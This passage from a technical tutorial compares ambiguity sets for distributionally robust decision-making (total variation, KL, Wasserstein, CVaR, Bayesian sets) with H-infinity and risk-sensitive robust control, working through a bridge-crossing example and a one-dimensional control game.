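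Whether the set of priors is convex makes no difference to an agent that commits first. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) shows that adding every mixture of the distributions in a set leaves the worst case unchanged, since a mixture's expected loss can't exceed the highest expected loss among its components. The proof is for distributions of random disturbances, but the same argument applies to priors. It explains why the game with independent priors for two bridges has no value. Mixtures of these priors include the one under which exactly one bridge is sound. A traveller who commits first in effect faces that prior, but when nature commits first, it is restricted to independent priors and can't choose that one.

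### What each kind of set lets nature do

Total variation distance is the share of the weight that nature moves:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\beta,\beta_0)=\tfrac12\sum_{\mu}|\beta(\mu)-\beta_0(\mu)|.$$

From the 50/50 prior, a radius of $\varepsilon$ lets nature lower the probability of a sound bridge to $0.5-\varepsilon$. Crossing is then worth $5-10\varepsilon$, which falls to the detour's 3 at $\varepsilon=0.2$. The distance does not depend on which models receive the weight. If the model class includes the locked gate from the earlier example, with a nominal probability of zero, a radius of 0.05 lets nature put 5% of the weight on it. This can increase the traveller's regret by up to 2.5, which is more than crossing's regret of 1.5 under the nominal prior.

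The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\beta_0)=\sum_{\mu}\beta(\mu)\log\frac{\beta(\mu)}{\beta_0(\mu)}$, rules out such a move. It is infinite if nature uses an environment with zero nominal probability, and putting all the weight on an environment with nominal probability 1/1,000 requires a radius of about 6.9. Lowering the probability of a sound bridge from 0.5 to 0.3 requires only 0.082. A KL constraint therefore protects against wrong weights on the environments in the nominal prior, but not against an environment the designer left out.

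Wasserstein distance depends on how much weight nature moves and how far, so the designer first has to define a distance between environments. Suppose each bridge holds with probability $h$, and the distance between two bridges is the difference in $h$. If half the bridges always hold and half never do, a radius of 0.2 lets nature turn two fifths of the sound bridges into ones that never hold, or turn every sound bridge into one that holds 60% of the time. Either change lowers the value of crossing from 5 to 3. More generally, if a policy's utility changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, a radius of $r$ can lower its average utility by at most $Kr$. It is hard to choose a distance that reflects what matters to the agent, because over a long horizon, two bridges that differ slightly in their daily chance of collapse can have very different utilities.

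Moment sets restrict averages, such as the mean of $h$, and Dellaporta and colleagues note that building one does not require an estimate of the whole distribution. Suppose the designer knows only that $h$ averages 0.5, and the traveller must cross twice to collect the reward of 10. If the two crossings hold independently, crossing has utility $10h^2$. This averages 5 if half the bridges always hold and half never do, but only 2.5 if every bridge holds half the time. Under the second prior, which is the worst one with that mean, a detour worth 3 is the better choice. For a single crossing, however, the set gives no protection, because $10h$ averages 5 under every prior in it.

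### Conditional value-at-risk as a limit on nature's weights

Some ambiguity sets are equivalent to familiar measures of risk. Let $\alpha$ be a fraction between 0 and 1, and let the CVaR of a policy be its average utility in the worst $\alpha$ of environments, measured by nominal probability. Here $\alpha$ is the size of the tail, so the risk level of 0.95 in Bongole and colleagues' regret bounds corresponds to $\alpha=0.05$. Then

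$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\min_{\beta}\Big\{\sum_{\mu}\beta(\mu)U(\pi,\mu)\;:\;0\le\beta(\mu)\le\frac{\beta_0(\mu)}{\alpha},\;\sum_{\mu}\beta(\mu)=1\Big\}.$$

Maximising CVaR at level $\alpha$ over environments is the same as playing against a nature that may multiply each environment's nominal weight by at most $1/\alpha$. For a fixed policy, nature minimises expected utility by giving as much weight as it can to the worst environment, then the next worst, until the weights add up to 1. The environments it uses then have a total nominal probability of $\alpha$, counting only part of the last one if its weight is below the limit. The policy's expected utility under these weights is therefore its average utility over the worst $\alpha$ fraction of the nominal distribution, which is the CVaR.

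In the bridge example, nature has no freedom at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=5/7$ it can multiply weights by up to 1.4, so it can raise the weak bridge's probability to 0.7, which makes crossing worth 3. For smaller $\alpha$ the traveller takes the detour, and at $\alpha=0.5$ or below nature can put all the weight on the weak bridge.

Bäuerle and Glauner prove a more general equivalence for sets of disturbance distributions. They describe each distribution by its density, the factor by which it multiplies nominal probabilities. Suppose a set is closed under rearranging these factors among outcomes, and has a member whose factors are the most spread out in a suitable sense. Then the worst-case expected cost is a weighted average of the cost's quantiles, with more weight on the worse ones. CVaR, which they call Expected Shortfall, is a special case. Their theorem assumes that no single outcome has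 positive probability under the nominal distribution, so it doesn't directly cover a finite model class, but the argument for CVaR above doesn't need this assumption. A Wasserstein set generally falls outside the theorem because it depends on which environments are close to each other.

CVaR over environments also differs from CVaR of the total reward. If a bridge is known to hold half the time, there is only one environment, and the CVaR over environments for crossing is 5 at every $\alpha$. But the traveller gets nothing in half of all attempts, so the CVaR of the total reward is 0 at $\alpha=0.5$. A designer who wants protection from bad luck as well as from a bad environment needs CVaR of the total reward.

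### A Kullback-Leibler penalty as exponential utility

Instead of setting a limit, the designer can charge nature for moving away from the nominal prior. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty and a parameter $\lambda>0$,

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\{U(\pi,\beta)+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\beta_0)\Big\}=-\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{\mu}\beta_0(\mu)\,e^{-\lambda U(\pi,\mu)}.$$

The proof takes one step. Write $Z$ for the sum on the right and define a tilted prior $\beta_\lambda(\mu)=\beta_0(\mu)e^{-\lambda U(\pi,\mu)}/Z$, which gives more weight to environments where the policy does badly. Substituting it into the definition of the divergence gives

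$$U(\pi,\beta)+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\beta_0)=-\frac1\lambda\log Z+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\beta_\lambda).$$

Only the last term depends on nature's choice. It is never negative, and it is zero when nature chooses $\beta_\lambda$.

The right-hand side of the first equation is the certain reward that someone with an exponential utility function would value as highly as the gamble. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the penalty on nature for departing from the prior, which makes the agent more cautious. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the same logarithm of averaged exponentials when they penalise departures from a model of outcomes. Risk-sensitive controllers also use it, but apply it to the cost accumulated in a single run.

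With the 50/50 prior, crossing has value $-\frac1\lambda\log\frac{1+e^{-10\lambda}}{2}$, which equals the detour's value of 3 at $\lambda\approx0.18$. For small $\lambda$, the formula is approximately the mean minus $\lambda/2$ times the variance. Here that is $5-12.5\lambda$, which puts the switch from crossing to the detour at $\lambda=0.16$.

The switching points for a choice between the two actions are:

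| Restriction on nature | Crossing gives way to the detour at | Nature's probability of a sound bridge, if the traveller crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | radius 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Kullback-Leibler limit | radius 0.082 | 0.3 |
| Weights at most $1/\alpha$ times nominal | $\alpha=5/7$ | 0.3 |
| Kullback-Leibler penalty | $\lambda\approx0.18$ | 0.14 |

The last row differs because the traveller's score includes the penalty imposed on nature. Crossing is worth only 1.42 under nature's prior, and the penalty adds 1.58. A penalty and a limit are related, but no single number converts one into the other for every policy.

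The penalty can also make randomising worthwhile. With a limit and utility as the payoff, the best policy at the bridge is always one of the two actions, except at the switching point. With the penalty, the traveller does better by crossing with probability $0.085/\lambda$ once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.085. At $\lambda=0.18$, the traveller crosses 47% of the time and scores 3.46 instead of 3. When the traveller seldom crosses, nature gains little from a pessimistic prior relative to the penalty, so some crossing remains worthwhile at any finite $\lambda$.

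### Ambiguity about the prior, the posterior and the data model

So far nature has distorted the prior. In other methods, it distorts the posterior after the data arrive, or the model that connects the environment to the data. These choices can lead to opposite advice for the traveller who looks at the planks for free and plans to cross only if there are no cracks. Cracks appear in 80% of weak bridges and 20% of sound ones.

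Suppose first that only the prior is in doubt. The plan's average utility is 8.6 if the bridge is sound and 2.4 if it is weak, so its worst-case utility within a total variation radius of $\varepsilon$ is $5.5-6.2\varepsilon$. The plan remains better than always taking the detour up to a radius of about 0.40, compared with 0.2 for a traveller who can't look, so evidence is more useful when the prior is in doubt.

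If the doubt is about what cracks mean, the prior stays at 50/50, but nature can change the chance of cracks by up to $\delta$ for each kind of bridge. It makes cracks more common on sound bridges and less common on weak ones, which lowers the plan's utility to $5.5-5\delta$. Always crossing still has utility 5, so above $\delta=0.1$ the traveller should ignore the planks and always cross. At $\delta=0.3$ nature can make cracks equally common on both kinds of bridge, so inspecting more planks cannot distinguish them.

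When the ambiguity is about the posterior, nature can reweight the environments after the traveller has inspected the bridge. After a clean inspection, the nominal probability of a weak bridge is 0.2. If nature can raise a weight to at most 1.4 times its nominal value, it can raise this probability to 0.37 by distorting the prior, but only to 0.28 by distorting the posterior. After an inspection that finds cracks, distorting the posterior has the larger effect, raising the probability to 1 rather than 0.90. The same $\alpha$ therefore gives different protection when applied to the prior than when applied to the posterior.

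Lin and Zhou (2023), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that apply a risk measure to the posterior in every round. If $b$ is the current posterior and $\theta$ the unknown parameter, the optimal expected cost satisfies

$$V(s,b)=\min_{a}\rho_b\Big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[C(s,a,\xi)+\gamma V(s',b')\big]\Big),$$

where $C$ is the immediate cost, $\xi$ the randomness in that round, $\gamma$ a discount factor, and $s'$ and $b'$ the next state and the updated posterior. The risk measure $\rho_b$ can be CVaR. By the equivalence above, nature then gets a new chance to reweight the posterior in each round. As data accumulate and the posterior concentrates on the true parameter, there is less to reweight, and the optimal value approaches that of the true process.

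Lin and Zhou prefer this to a distributionally robust process, which they consider prone to excessive caution. They also object that its distribution over parameters doesn't respond to the data, so a plan that was optimal at the start may not be optimal later by the same criterion. The game with an ambiguous prior does respond to the data, since Bayes' theorem updates every prior in the set. Its optimal plan can still stop being optimal, though, because the prior that is worst before the inspection need not be the worst one after it.

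Gotoh and colleagues separate doubt about the posterior from doubt about outcomes. They consider a single decision made with a posterior $\rho$ over $\theta$ and a model of the outcome $Y$ given $\theta$. Nature may distort the posterior within radius $\varepsilon$ and the outcome model within radius $\delta$. For small Kullback-Leibler sets, the worst-case expected cost is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[f]+\sqrt{2\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[\sigma(f\mid\theta)\big]+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\;\sigma_\rho\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid\theta]\big),$$

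where $\sigma$ denotes a standard deviation. The last term measures how much the expected cost depends on the unknown parameter, and it vanishes as the agent learns $\theta$. The middle term measures the variation that remains even when $\theta$ is known, so it usually persists. The approximation works well at the bridge, where the utility of crossing has a standard deviation of 5 across environments. It predicts a switch to the detour at $\varepsilon=0.08$, and the exact figure is 0.082.

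Their numerical example is a seller whose expected demand falls linearly with price, with unknown intercept and slope. The nominal best price is \$5, which gives an expected revenue of \$12.50. When the posterior is wide, the seller can greatly reduce sensitivity to the posterior while losing little expected revenue. When it is narrow, the possible reduction is smaller but also less needed. Sensitivity to the demand model is proportional to the price, whatever the posterior. By their formulas, charging \$4 instead of \$5 reduces this sensitivity by 20% and expected revenue by only 4%.

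### Why a credible region is larger than necessary

A posterior can also determine which environments nature may use. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) studies this for programs that must choose a policy from logged data, without further trials. For each state and action, nature separately picks transition probabilities from a ball around an estimate. Petrik and Russell aim to find a policy and a lower bound on its true return that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

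A standard method sets the radius of each ball by a general inequality that uses no prior. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $n$ observations of the state-action pair and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the radius is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}},$$

measured by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation. With 20 states, 2 actions and 95% confidence, the designer needs about 1,030 observations of every state-action pair to bring the radius down to 0.2. A Bayesian credible region uses the posterior instead. It is the smallest ball around the posterior mean that contains the true probabilities with the required posterior probability. An informative prior can make it much smaller.

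Petrik and Russell argue that even a credible region is larger than the guarantee requires, for two reasons. First, if the region contains the true probabilities, the lower bound holds at once for every value function (a table of expected future rewards from each state), including one chosen with knowledge of those probabilities. The designer needs the bound only for the value function that the robust calculation produces, which can't depend on the unknown true probabilities. Second, the region covers every policy, although the designer will deploy only one. The set therefore doesn't have to contain the true probabilities, as long as it contains some probabilities that are at least as bad for that policy's value function.

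As a simple analogue, suppose the traveller starts from a uniform prior on the probability that a bridge holds, then sees it hold eight times and fail twice. The usual 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, runs from 0.48 to 0.94, and its lower end guarantees a value of 4.8 for crossing. But a bridge that is better than expected can't hurt a traveller who crosses, so the full 5% can go on the lower side. This raises the lower limit to 0.53 and the guarantee to 5.3, with the same 95% probability.

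With many states, the harmful direction depends on the value function, which depends on the set. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, therefore iterates. It starts with one value function and uses posterior samples to find how low the expected next-state value could plausibly be. Then it builds the smallest ball that reaches that level and solves the robust problem. If the solution's value function isn't covered, the algorithm adds it to the list of value functions and repeats. It may never stop by itself, in which case the designer can use credible regions wherever the value function still isn't covered.

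They tested the methods on 200 simulated datasets for one state and action with five possible next states. At 95% confidence, a method should fail, meaning that its bound exceeds the true return, in about 5% of cases. The credible region and the general inequality never failed, while RSVF failed in 5% of cases, as intended. In two complete decision problems, none of the robust methods failed, so even RSVF was too cautious, although its bounds were tighter. In an earlier version of the work, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) found bounds almost twice as tight as those from credible regions in a problem about controlling an invasive species. They attributed the remaining caution to adding up failure probabilities over all states, to approximations in the sets, and to letting nature choose separately in each state. In the single-state tests, the true probabilities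 came from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so those tests don't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

### When no member of the model family is right

Dellaporta and colleagues examine a different error, in which no parameter value describes the data correctly. They compare several Bayesian sets. An earlier method by Shapiro, Zhou and Lin finds the worst outcome distribution near each possible parameter value and averages the costs over the posterior. With their own earlier sets, Dellaporta and colleagues instead find a single worst distribution, either near the posterior's overall prediction or close to the model's distributions on average over the posterior. All of these methods use Kullback-Leibler divergence and an ordinary posterior, which outliers can distort.

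In one example, 20% of the training data are outliers. The true distribution has a divergence of 0.38 from the posterior's prediction, while a wrong distribution with too high a mean has a divergence of only 0.18. Any ball large enough to contain the true distribution therefore also contains the wrong one. The new method, DRO-RoBAS, instead derives beliefs about the parameter from a flexible posterior over the data distribution, and measures distance by maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many test functions under two distributions. The true distribution is then closer than the wrong one, at a distance of 0.55 rather than 0.65.

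The tests of DRO-RoBAS used a newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how much to stock before knowing the demand, with 20 observations and 100 repetitions. The older Bayesian sets did better when the model was correct and the data were clean. With 10% or 20% contamination in the training data, DRO-RoBAS gave a better combination of average cost and variability. Its advantage was smaller when demand had two peaks but the model had only one. A method that used the same distance but no model had a lower average cost than DRO-RoBAS at most small radii with one product. With five products, it had both lower cost and lower variability. Robust Bayesian sets are therefore most useful when the designer has a reason to use a parametric model but suspects that the data are contaminated. They also take more computation.

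### Choosing the radius

If the prior describes how often different environments occur, the designer can estimate it and choose a radius that covers the likely error. Suppose the traveller surveys $n$ bridges and finds that half are sound. The 95% margin of error is then roughly $0.98/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.2 for 24 bridges. A traveller who uses this margin as the total variation radius takes the detour after surveying fewer than 24 bridges and crosses after surveying more.

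*Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (Ma, Chen and Chen, 2025) applies distributionally robust optimisation to a fixed list of distributions with unknown weights, which is close to a prior over finitely many environments. Its problems include games in which several investors respond to one another. The designer chooses a tolerance around the true weights, and a tolerance of zero gives the ordinary risk-neutral problem. Because the true weights are unknown, the method finds the smallest ball around an estimate that contains the whole tolerance region with a chosen posterior probability. As data accumulate, the estimation error shrinks but the tolerance remains, so the designer can separate caution due to limited data from caution due to preference.

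Ma and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the probability in such a guarantee. A frequentist guarantee holds in, say, 95% of repeated datasets, whatever the truth is. A posterior guarantee means that, given the observed data and the prior, the truth is in the set with 95% probability. If the prior is badly wrong, a posterior guarantee can fail much more than 5% of the time.

Coverage has no clear meaning when the prior only expresses a belief about one unknown environment, because there is no true prior for the set to contain. The designer can instead choose the radius by considering which priors would change the decision. The traveller changes course if the probability of a sound bridge could be as low as 0.3, and it is easier to judge whether that probability is plausible than to judge a radius of 0.082. For larger problems, Gotoh and colleagues recommend solving the problem at several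 radii and plotting expected performance against sensitivity. The designer can then stop at the point where reducing sensitivity further would greatly lower expected performance.

If the radius is too small, the true distribution lies outside the set, and performance on new data is worse than the calculated worst case more often than the stated confidence allows. If the radius is too large, the bound almost never fails, as in Petrik and Russell's complete decision problems, but the policy gives up reward to guard against improbable distributions. In the bridge example, raising the radius from just below 0.2 to just above it reduces expected utility under the nominal prior from 5 to 3.

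More data won't always justify a smaller radius. Dellaporta and colleagues' guarantee requires a radius at least as large as the sum of two terms. One is an estimation error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. The other is the distance from the true distribution to the nearest member of the model family, which doesn't depend on $n$. The designer can use the guarantee to set the radius only with a reasonable estimate of that distance.

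## Letting nature disturb the system at every step, as in robust control

In the games so far, nature chooses a distribution over environments before the agent acts, and the environment then stays fixed. In robust control, the designer has a single nominal model of the system, and nature disturbs the system at every step. The controller (the engineers' word for a policy) has to keep the resulting damage in proportion to the size of the disturbances.

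### An optimal controller without a safety margin

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) method is a standard way to design a controller. In its model, the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the control and Gaussian noise. The cost adds up the squares of the control effort and of the state's distance from its target. In the resulting controller, a Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy measurements, and a feedback rule multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain. If the model is right, no other controller has a lower average cost.

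A controller that can measure the whole state exactly doesn't need the filter, and it is guaranteed to keep the system stable even if the actuator, such as a motor or valve, delivers only a little over half of what the controller commands. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the full LQG controller, which includes the filter, guarantees no margin for such errors.

His counterexample has two state variables, one control $u$ and one noisy measurement $y$:

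$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

The dots denote rates of change. The noise $w$ has intensity $\sigma$, the measurement noise $v$ has intensity 1, and the running cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$. Suppose that the actuator multiplies every command by a factor $m$, while the filter assumes that $m=1$. The system can be stable only if

$$m<1+\frac{1}{fd},\qquad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\quad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

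With $q=\sigma=60$, both $f$ and $d$ are 10, so an actuator that is more than 1% too strong makes the system unstable. Larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ make this margin arbitrarily small. The controller is still optimal on average if $m=1$, but assuming this amounts to using a prior that puts all its weight on that value. Doyle suggested that adding fictitious noise when designing the filter might help, which means using a model that is deliberately more pessimistic than the designer's best guess.

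### Pricing the opponent's energy

The main approach to robust control, called H∞ control, drops the probabilities. Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, describe it for a system

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad J(u,w)=\sum_t \big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\big),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are known matrices, $Q$ and $R$ set the cost of deviations and of control, and $w_t$ is a disturbance. The energy of a disturbance is $\sum_t\|w_t\|^2$, its total squared size. For a chosen attenuation level $\gamma$, the designer looks for a controller that satisfies

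$$J(u,w)\le\gamma^2\sum_t\|w_t\|^2$$

for every disturbance of finite energy when the system starts at rest. Each unit of energy may therefore cause a cost of at most $\gamma^2$. For a linear system, the worst ratio equals the square of the highest peak in its response to disturbances of different frequencies. The name H∞ refers to this peak.

The designer turns this into a zero-sum game by subtracting $\gamma^2$ times the disturbance's energy from $J(u,w)$. The controller minimises the resulting payoff, $J(u,w)-\gamma^2\sum_t\|w_t\|^2$, and nature maximises it. Suppose the game has a saddle point, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone. When the system starts at rest, the game's value is 0. No disturbance can then give nature a payoff above 0 against the saddle-point controller, so $J(u,w)\le\gamma^2\sum_t\|w_t\|^2$, which is the bound the designer wanted.

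Robust control and the worst-case prior share an origin. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, write that control engineers recognised the role of game theory in the 1960s and took the term "minimax controller" from the statistical decision theory of the 1950s, the field that Wald founded. Early attempts at minimax control produced no general methods, because a controller acts over time and the theory of games played over time was still new.

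### Solving a one-dimensional game

Let the state be a single number $x$, let the next state be $x+u+w$, and let each round add $x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2$ to the payoff. With an unlimited horizon, the value of the game from state $x$ has the form $Px^2$ for some number $P$, and it satisfies

$$Px^2=\min_u\max_w\big\{x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2+P(x+u+w)^2\big\}.$$

Nature's choice comes first in the calculation. Write $y=x+u$ for the position that the controller is aiming at. Nature maximises $P(y+w)^2-\gamma^2w^2$. If $P$ is greater than $\gamma^2$, larger disturbances always pay, and nature's payoff has no upper limit. If $P$ is smaller, the best disturbance is

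$$w=\frac{P}{\gamma^2-P}\,y,\qquad\text{which yields }Fy^2\text{ with }F=\frac{\gamma^2P}{\gamma^2-P}.$$

The controller then minimises $u^2+F(x+u)^2$. The solution is $u=-Kx$ with gain $K=F/(1+F)$, and the minimum is $Kx^2$. Adding the $x^2$ for the present state gives $P=1+K$. Substituting for $F$ and simplifying leaves

$$\Big(1-\frac1{\gamma^2}\Big)(P^2-P)=1,\qquad P=\frac12\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4}{1-1/\gamma^2}}\right).$$

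When $\gamma$ is infinite, the penalty rules out any disturbance, and the formula gives the ordinary optimal gain of 0.618. At $\gamma=2$ the gain is 0.758. As $\gamma$ falls towards $\sqrt2$, both $P$ and $\gamma^2$ approach 2 and the gain approaches 1.

A gain of 1 cancels the whole state in every round, so the next state is just the latest push. Each push $w$ contributes $w^2$ as a deviation and another $w^2$ as the effort of removing it, for a total of exactly 2 per unit of energy. A smaller gain lets a constant push build up, and a larger one overcorrects when pushes alternate in direction. No controller, with or without memory, can guarantee less than 2. If $\gamma$ is below $\sqrt2$, working backwards round by round eventually gives a $P$ above $\gamma^2$, and nature's payoff is then unlimited.

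| Design | Gain | Average cost per round under random noise of variance 1 | Worst-case cost per unit of disturbance energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 0.618 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| $\gamma=2$ | 0.758 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| $\gamma=\sqrt2$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The design for $\gamma=2$ lowers the worst case by about a quarter and raises the average cost by only 3%. The design for the lowest feasible $\gamma$ raises the average cost by 24%, so designers often choose a larger value.

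With several state variables, $P$ becomes a matrix and its equation is called a Riccati equation. A controller that has only noisy measurements needs two such equations, one for control and one for estimation. *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems* shows that a controller exists for a given $\gamma$ if and only if both equations have positive definite stabilising solutions and the largest eigenvalue of their product is below $\gamma^2$. *Interplay Between Game Theory and Control Theory* (2020) also lets nature choose the starting state, but penalises that choice by $\gamma^2$ times the state's squared size.

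### Treating a wrong model as a disturbance

Doyle's actuator multiplies every command by the same factor, whereas nature in the H∞ game can push however it likes. The guarantee still covers the actuator, because its error has the same effect as a disturbance. In the one-dimensional system, an actuator that delivers $mu$ instead of $u$ acts like a disturbance $w=(m-1)u$. From a starting state $x_0$, the saddle-point controller then satisfies

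$$\sum_t(x_t^2+u_t^2)\le Px_0^2+\gamma^2(m-1)^2\sum_t u_t^2.$$

If $\gamma|m-1|$ is below 1, the last term is smaller than the control effort on the left, so the total cost is finite and the system is stable. At $\gamma=2$, the condition holds for any $m$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

The true range for a fixed factor is wider. With a gain of 0.758 the system is stable for any $m$ between 0 and 2.64. The H∞ guarantee is narrower because it also covers factors that change from round to round and errors that depend on the whole history. An engineer who knows that $m$ is constant therefore accepts a narrower guaranteed range in exchange for protection that isn't needed. The lowest feasible $\gamma$ also varies from system to system, so the margin the method provides is specific to each design.

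### Giving nature a budget instead of a price

A designer may know the maximum total energy of the disturbances. *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems* (Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings, 2025) solves the control problem with a fixed limit on this energy and shows that the best controller is in general nonlinear, even though the system is linear. This controller is the linear H∞ controller near the target, but far from the target it approaches the ordinary controller designed without an opponent.

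The one-dimensional example shows why. Nature has one unit of energy, and the horizon is long. The gain in the controller's first move is 1 if the starting state is within 1.73 of the target, 0.758 at a distance of 4.76, and approaches 0.618 as the distance grows. The same budget matters less when the system starts far from the target, because most of the loss then comes from the starting state. With a fixed penalty on nature's energy instead of a fixed budget, the gain would be the same at every distance.

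A budget can also remove the saddle point. Suppose there is one round with cost $(u+w)^2+u^2$, and nature's push $w$ must lie between −1 and 1. If the controller commits first, its best choice is to do nothing, and nature makes the cost 1. If nature commits first to a push of 1, the controller responds with $-0.5$ and the cost is only 0.5. Nature can close this gap by choosing −1 or 1 with equal probability. The controller's best response is then to do nothing, and the cost is 1 whichever side commits first. Nature had to randomise in the same way in the two-bridge game, over which bridge was sound. In the dynamic problem, Mannini and colleagues credit Didinsky and Başar with showing that some starting states have a saddle point without randomisation while others require it.

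If the penalty in the one-round game exceeds 1 per unit of energy, nature no longer gains from large pushes. Both sides then choose 0, and neither has a reason to randomise. The condition $P<\gamma^2$ has the same effect in the longer game.

### Risk-sensitive control and relative entropy

H∞ control makes no assumption about how likely a disturbance is, but the same controllers can be derived from a probabilistic model. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, studied controllers that minimise the expected exponential of a quadratic cost. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, an equivalent criterion is

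$$\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_t(x_t^2+u_t^2)\Big)\Big].$$

A positive $\lambda$ gives extra weight to runs that go badly. In the one-dimensional system, averaging over the noise in one round gives

$$\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda P(y+w)^2}\big]=\frac{P}{1-2\lambda P}\,y^2+\text{constant}.$$

If $\lambda=1/(2\gamma^2)$, the coefficient of $y^2$ equals the game's $F$, so the two controllers are the same. For example, $\lambda=1/8$ corresponds to $\gamma=2$ and a gain of 0.758. At $\lambda=1/4$, which corresponds to $\gamma=\sqrt2$, the criterion is infinite over a long horizon for every controller.

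Jacobson found a game corresponding to each sign of $\lambda$. The other player is an opponent when $\lambda$ is positive and a partner who pushes the system towards its target when $\lambda$ is negative. With $\lambda=-1/8$ the gain falls to 0.52, because the controller is designed to rely on the partner's help. Peter Whittle later solved the version in which the controller has only noisy measurements.

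Many controllers can satisfy the same H∞ bound, and the risk-sensitive controller is only one of them, so the two methods are not equivalent. In the example, every constant gain between 0.58 and 1.21 keeps the cost below 4 per unit of energy, including the ordinary gain of 0.618. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, show that the risk-sensitive controller is the one that maximises an entropy integral, which measures how far the system's response stays below the bound across all frequencies. A review of a longer paper, *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988), describes a formula for all controllers that meet the bound.

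The exponential appears for the same reason as in the game with a Kullback-Leibler (relative entropy) penalty on the prior. Shifting the mean of Gaussian noise with variance 1 by $\bar w$ produces a divergence of $\bar w^2/2$ from the original, so the energy penalty $\gamma^2\bar w^2$ equals $2\gamma^2$ times this divergence. If nature can choose any noise distribution under the same penalty on divergence, it also increases the variance, to 1.78 at $\gamma=2$. The extra variance adds a cost that doesn't depend on the state, so the best gain stays the same.

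Nature now chooses probability distributions, so this version of robust control is also a form of distributionally robust optimisation. Ian Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis developed it in 2000 for sets of noise distributions defined by relative entropy. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use the same penalty to describe households and policymakers who have one model of the economy but suspect it is somewhat wrong.

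Economists who follow this approach often set the penalty by asking how easily a statistician could distinguish nature's distorted model from the nominal one. Suppose nature shifts only the mean of the noise in the one-dimensional example at $\gamma=2$. A statistician with 50 rounds of data would choose the wrong model roughly a quarter of the time. This distortion is hard to rule out, so it is reasonable to guard against it. Someone who already has 50 rounds of data has less reason to worry about a distortion that those data would almost always expose.

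Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, apply the same idea to systems that may be nonlinear. They assume that the equation of motion is known but the noise distribution is not, and they let nature choose a distribution from an ambiguity set at every step. They also distinguish between a nature that sees the controller's current action and one that doesn't. An investor's trades can move the market, so it makes sense to let nature react to them. In a workshop, the time until the next order arrives shouldn't depend on how fast the manager chooses to work, so letting nature react would make the controller too cautious. If nature can't see the current action, the best controller may have to randomise.

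Knowing the equation of motion makes it easier to learn about the noise, because each observation of the noise is informative about every state. Wang and colleagues show that with a Wasserstein set and $n$ observations, the error in the estimated worst-case value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and that no method can improve on this rate.

### What matches the game over priors

We can make the two games coincide by treating each complete sequence of disturbances as an environment, much as Min and Russo treat sequences of hidden conditions in bandits. The model class then consists of all sequences with finite energy, and the payoff is the cost minus the energy charge. Karapetyan and colleagues note that nature doesn't need to react during play, because it can compute its worst sequence in advance from the starting state, and this sequence still forms a saddle point with the feedback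 controller. The worst-case prior then puts all its weight on a single sequence.

Training only against that prior would fail in the way described earlier for the bridge. At $\gamma=2$ the worst sequence pushes the state outwards by 0.19 times its current value in each round. A fixed schedule of control moves, computed in advance for this sequence, does exactly as well against it as the feedback controller. But if the actual disturbances differ, the fixed schedule can't correct the error, and the system drifts. Both policies are optimal under the worst-case prior, but only the feedback controller satisfies the bound for every disturbance.

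In a typical learning problem, the history is evidence about a fixed environment. In contrast, the H∞ model class contains every continuation of every past disturbance sequence, so earlier disturbances provide no evidence about later ones. An H∞ controller with noisy measurements estimates the current state, but it doesn't learn which system it is controlling.

Suppose, for example, that the next state is $x+bu$, where $b$ is either 1 or −1, and the designer doesn't know which. No constant gain works for both values, because a gain that stabilises one system destabilises the other. If $b=1$ is the nominal model, the other case acts like a disturbance of $-2u$, and the argument used for the actuator would require a $\gamma$ below 0.5. The lowest feasible level is $\sqrt2$, so H∞ control offers no guarantee. A learning agent can apply a tiny test input, see which way the state moves, and then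 control the system optimally. Starting from a state of 1, its total loss is about 2.62, compared with 1.62 for an agent that knew $b$ from the start.

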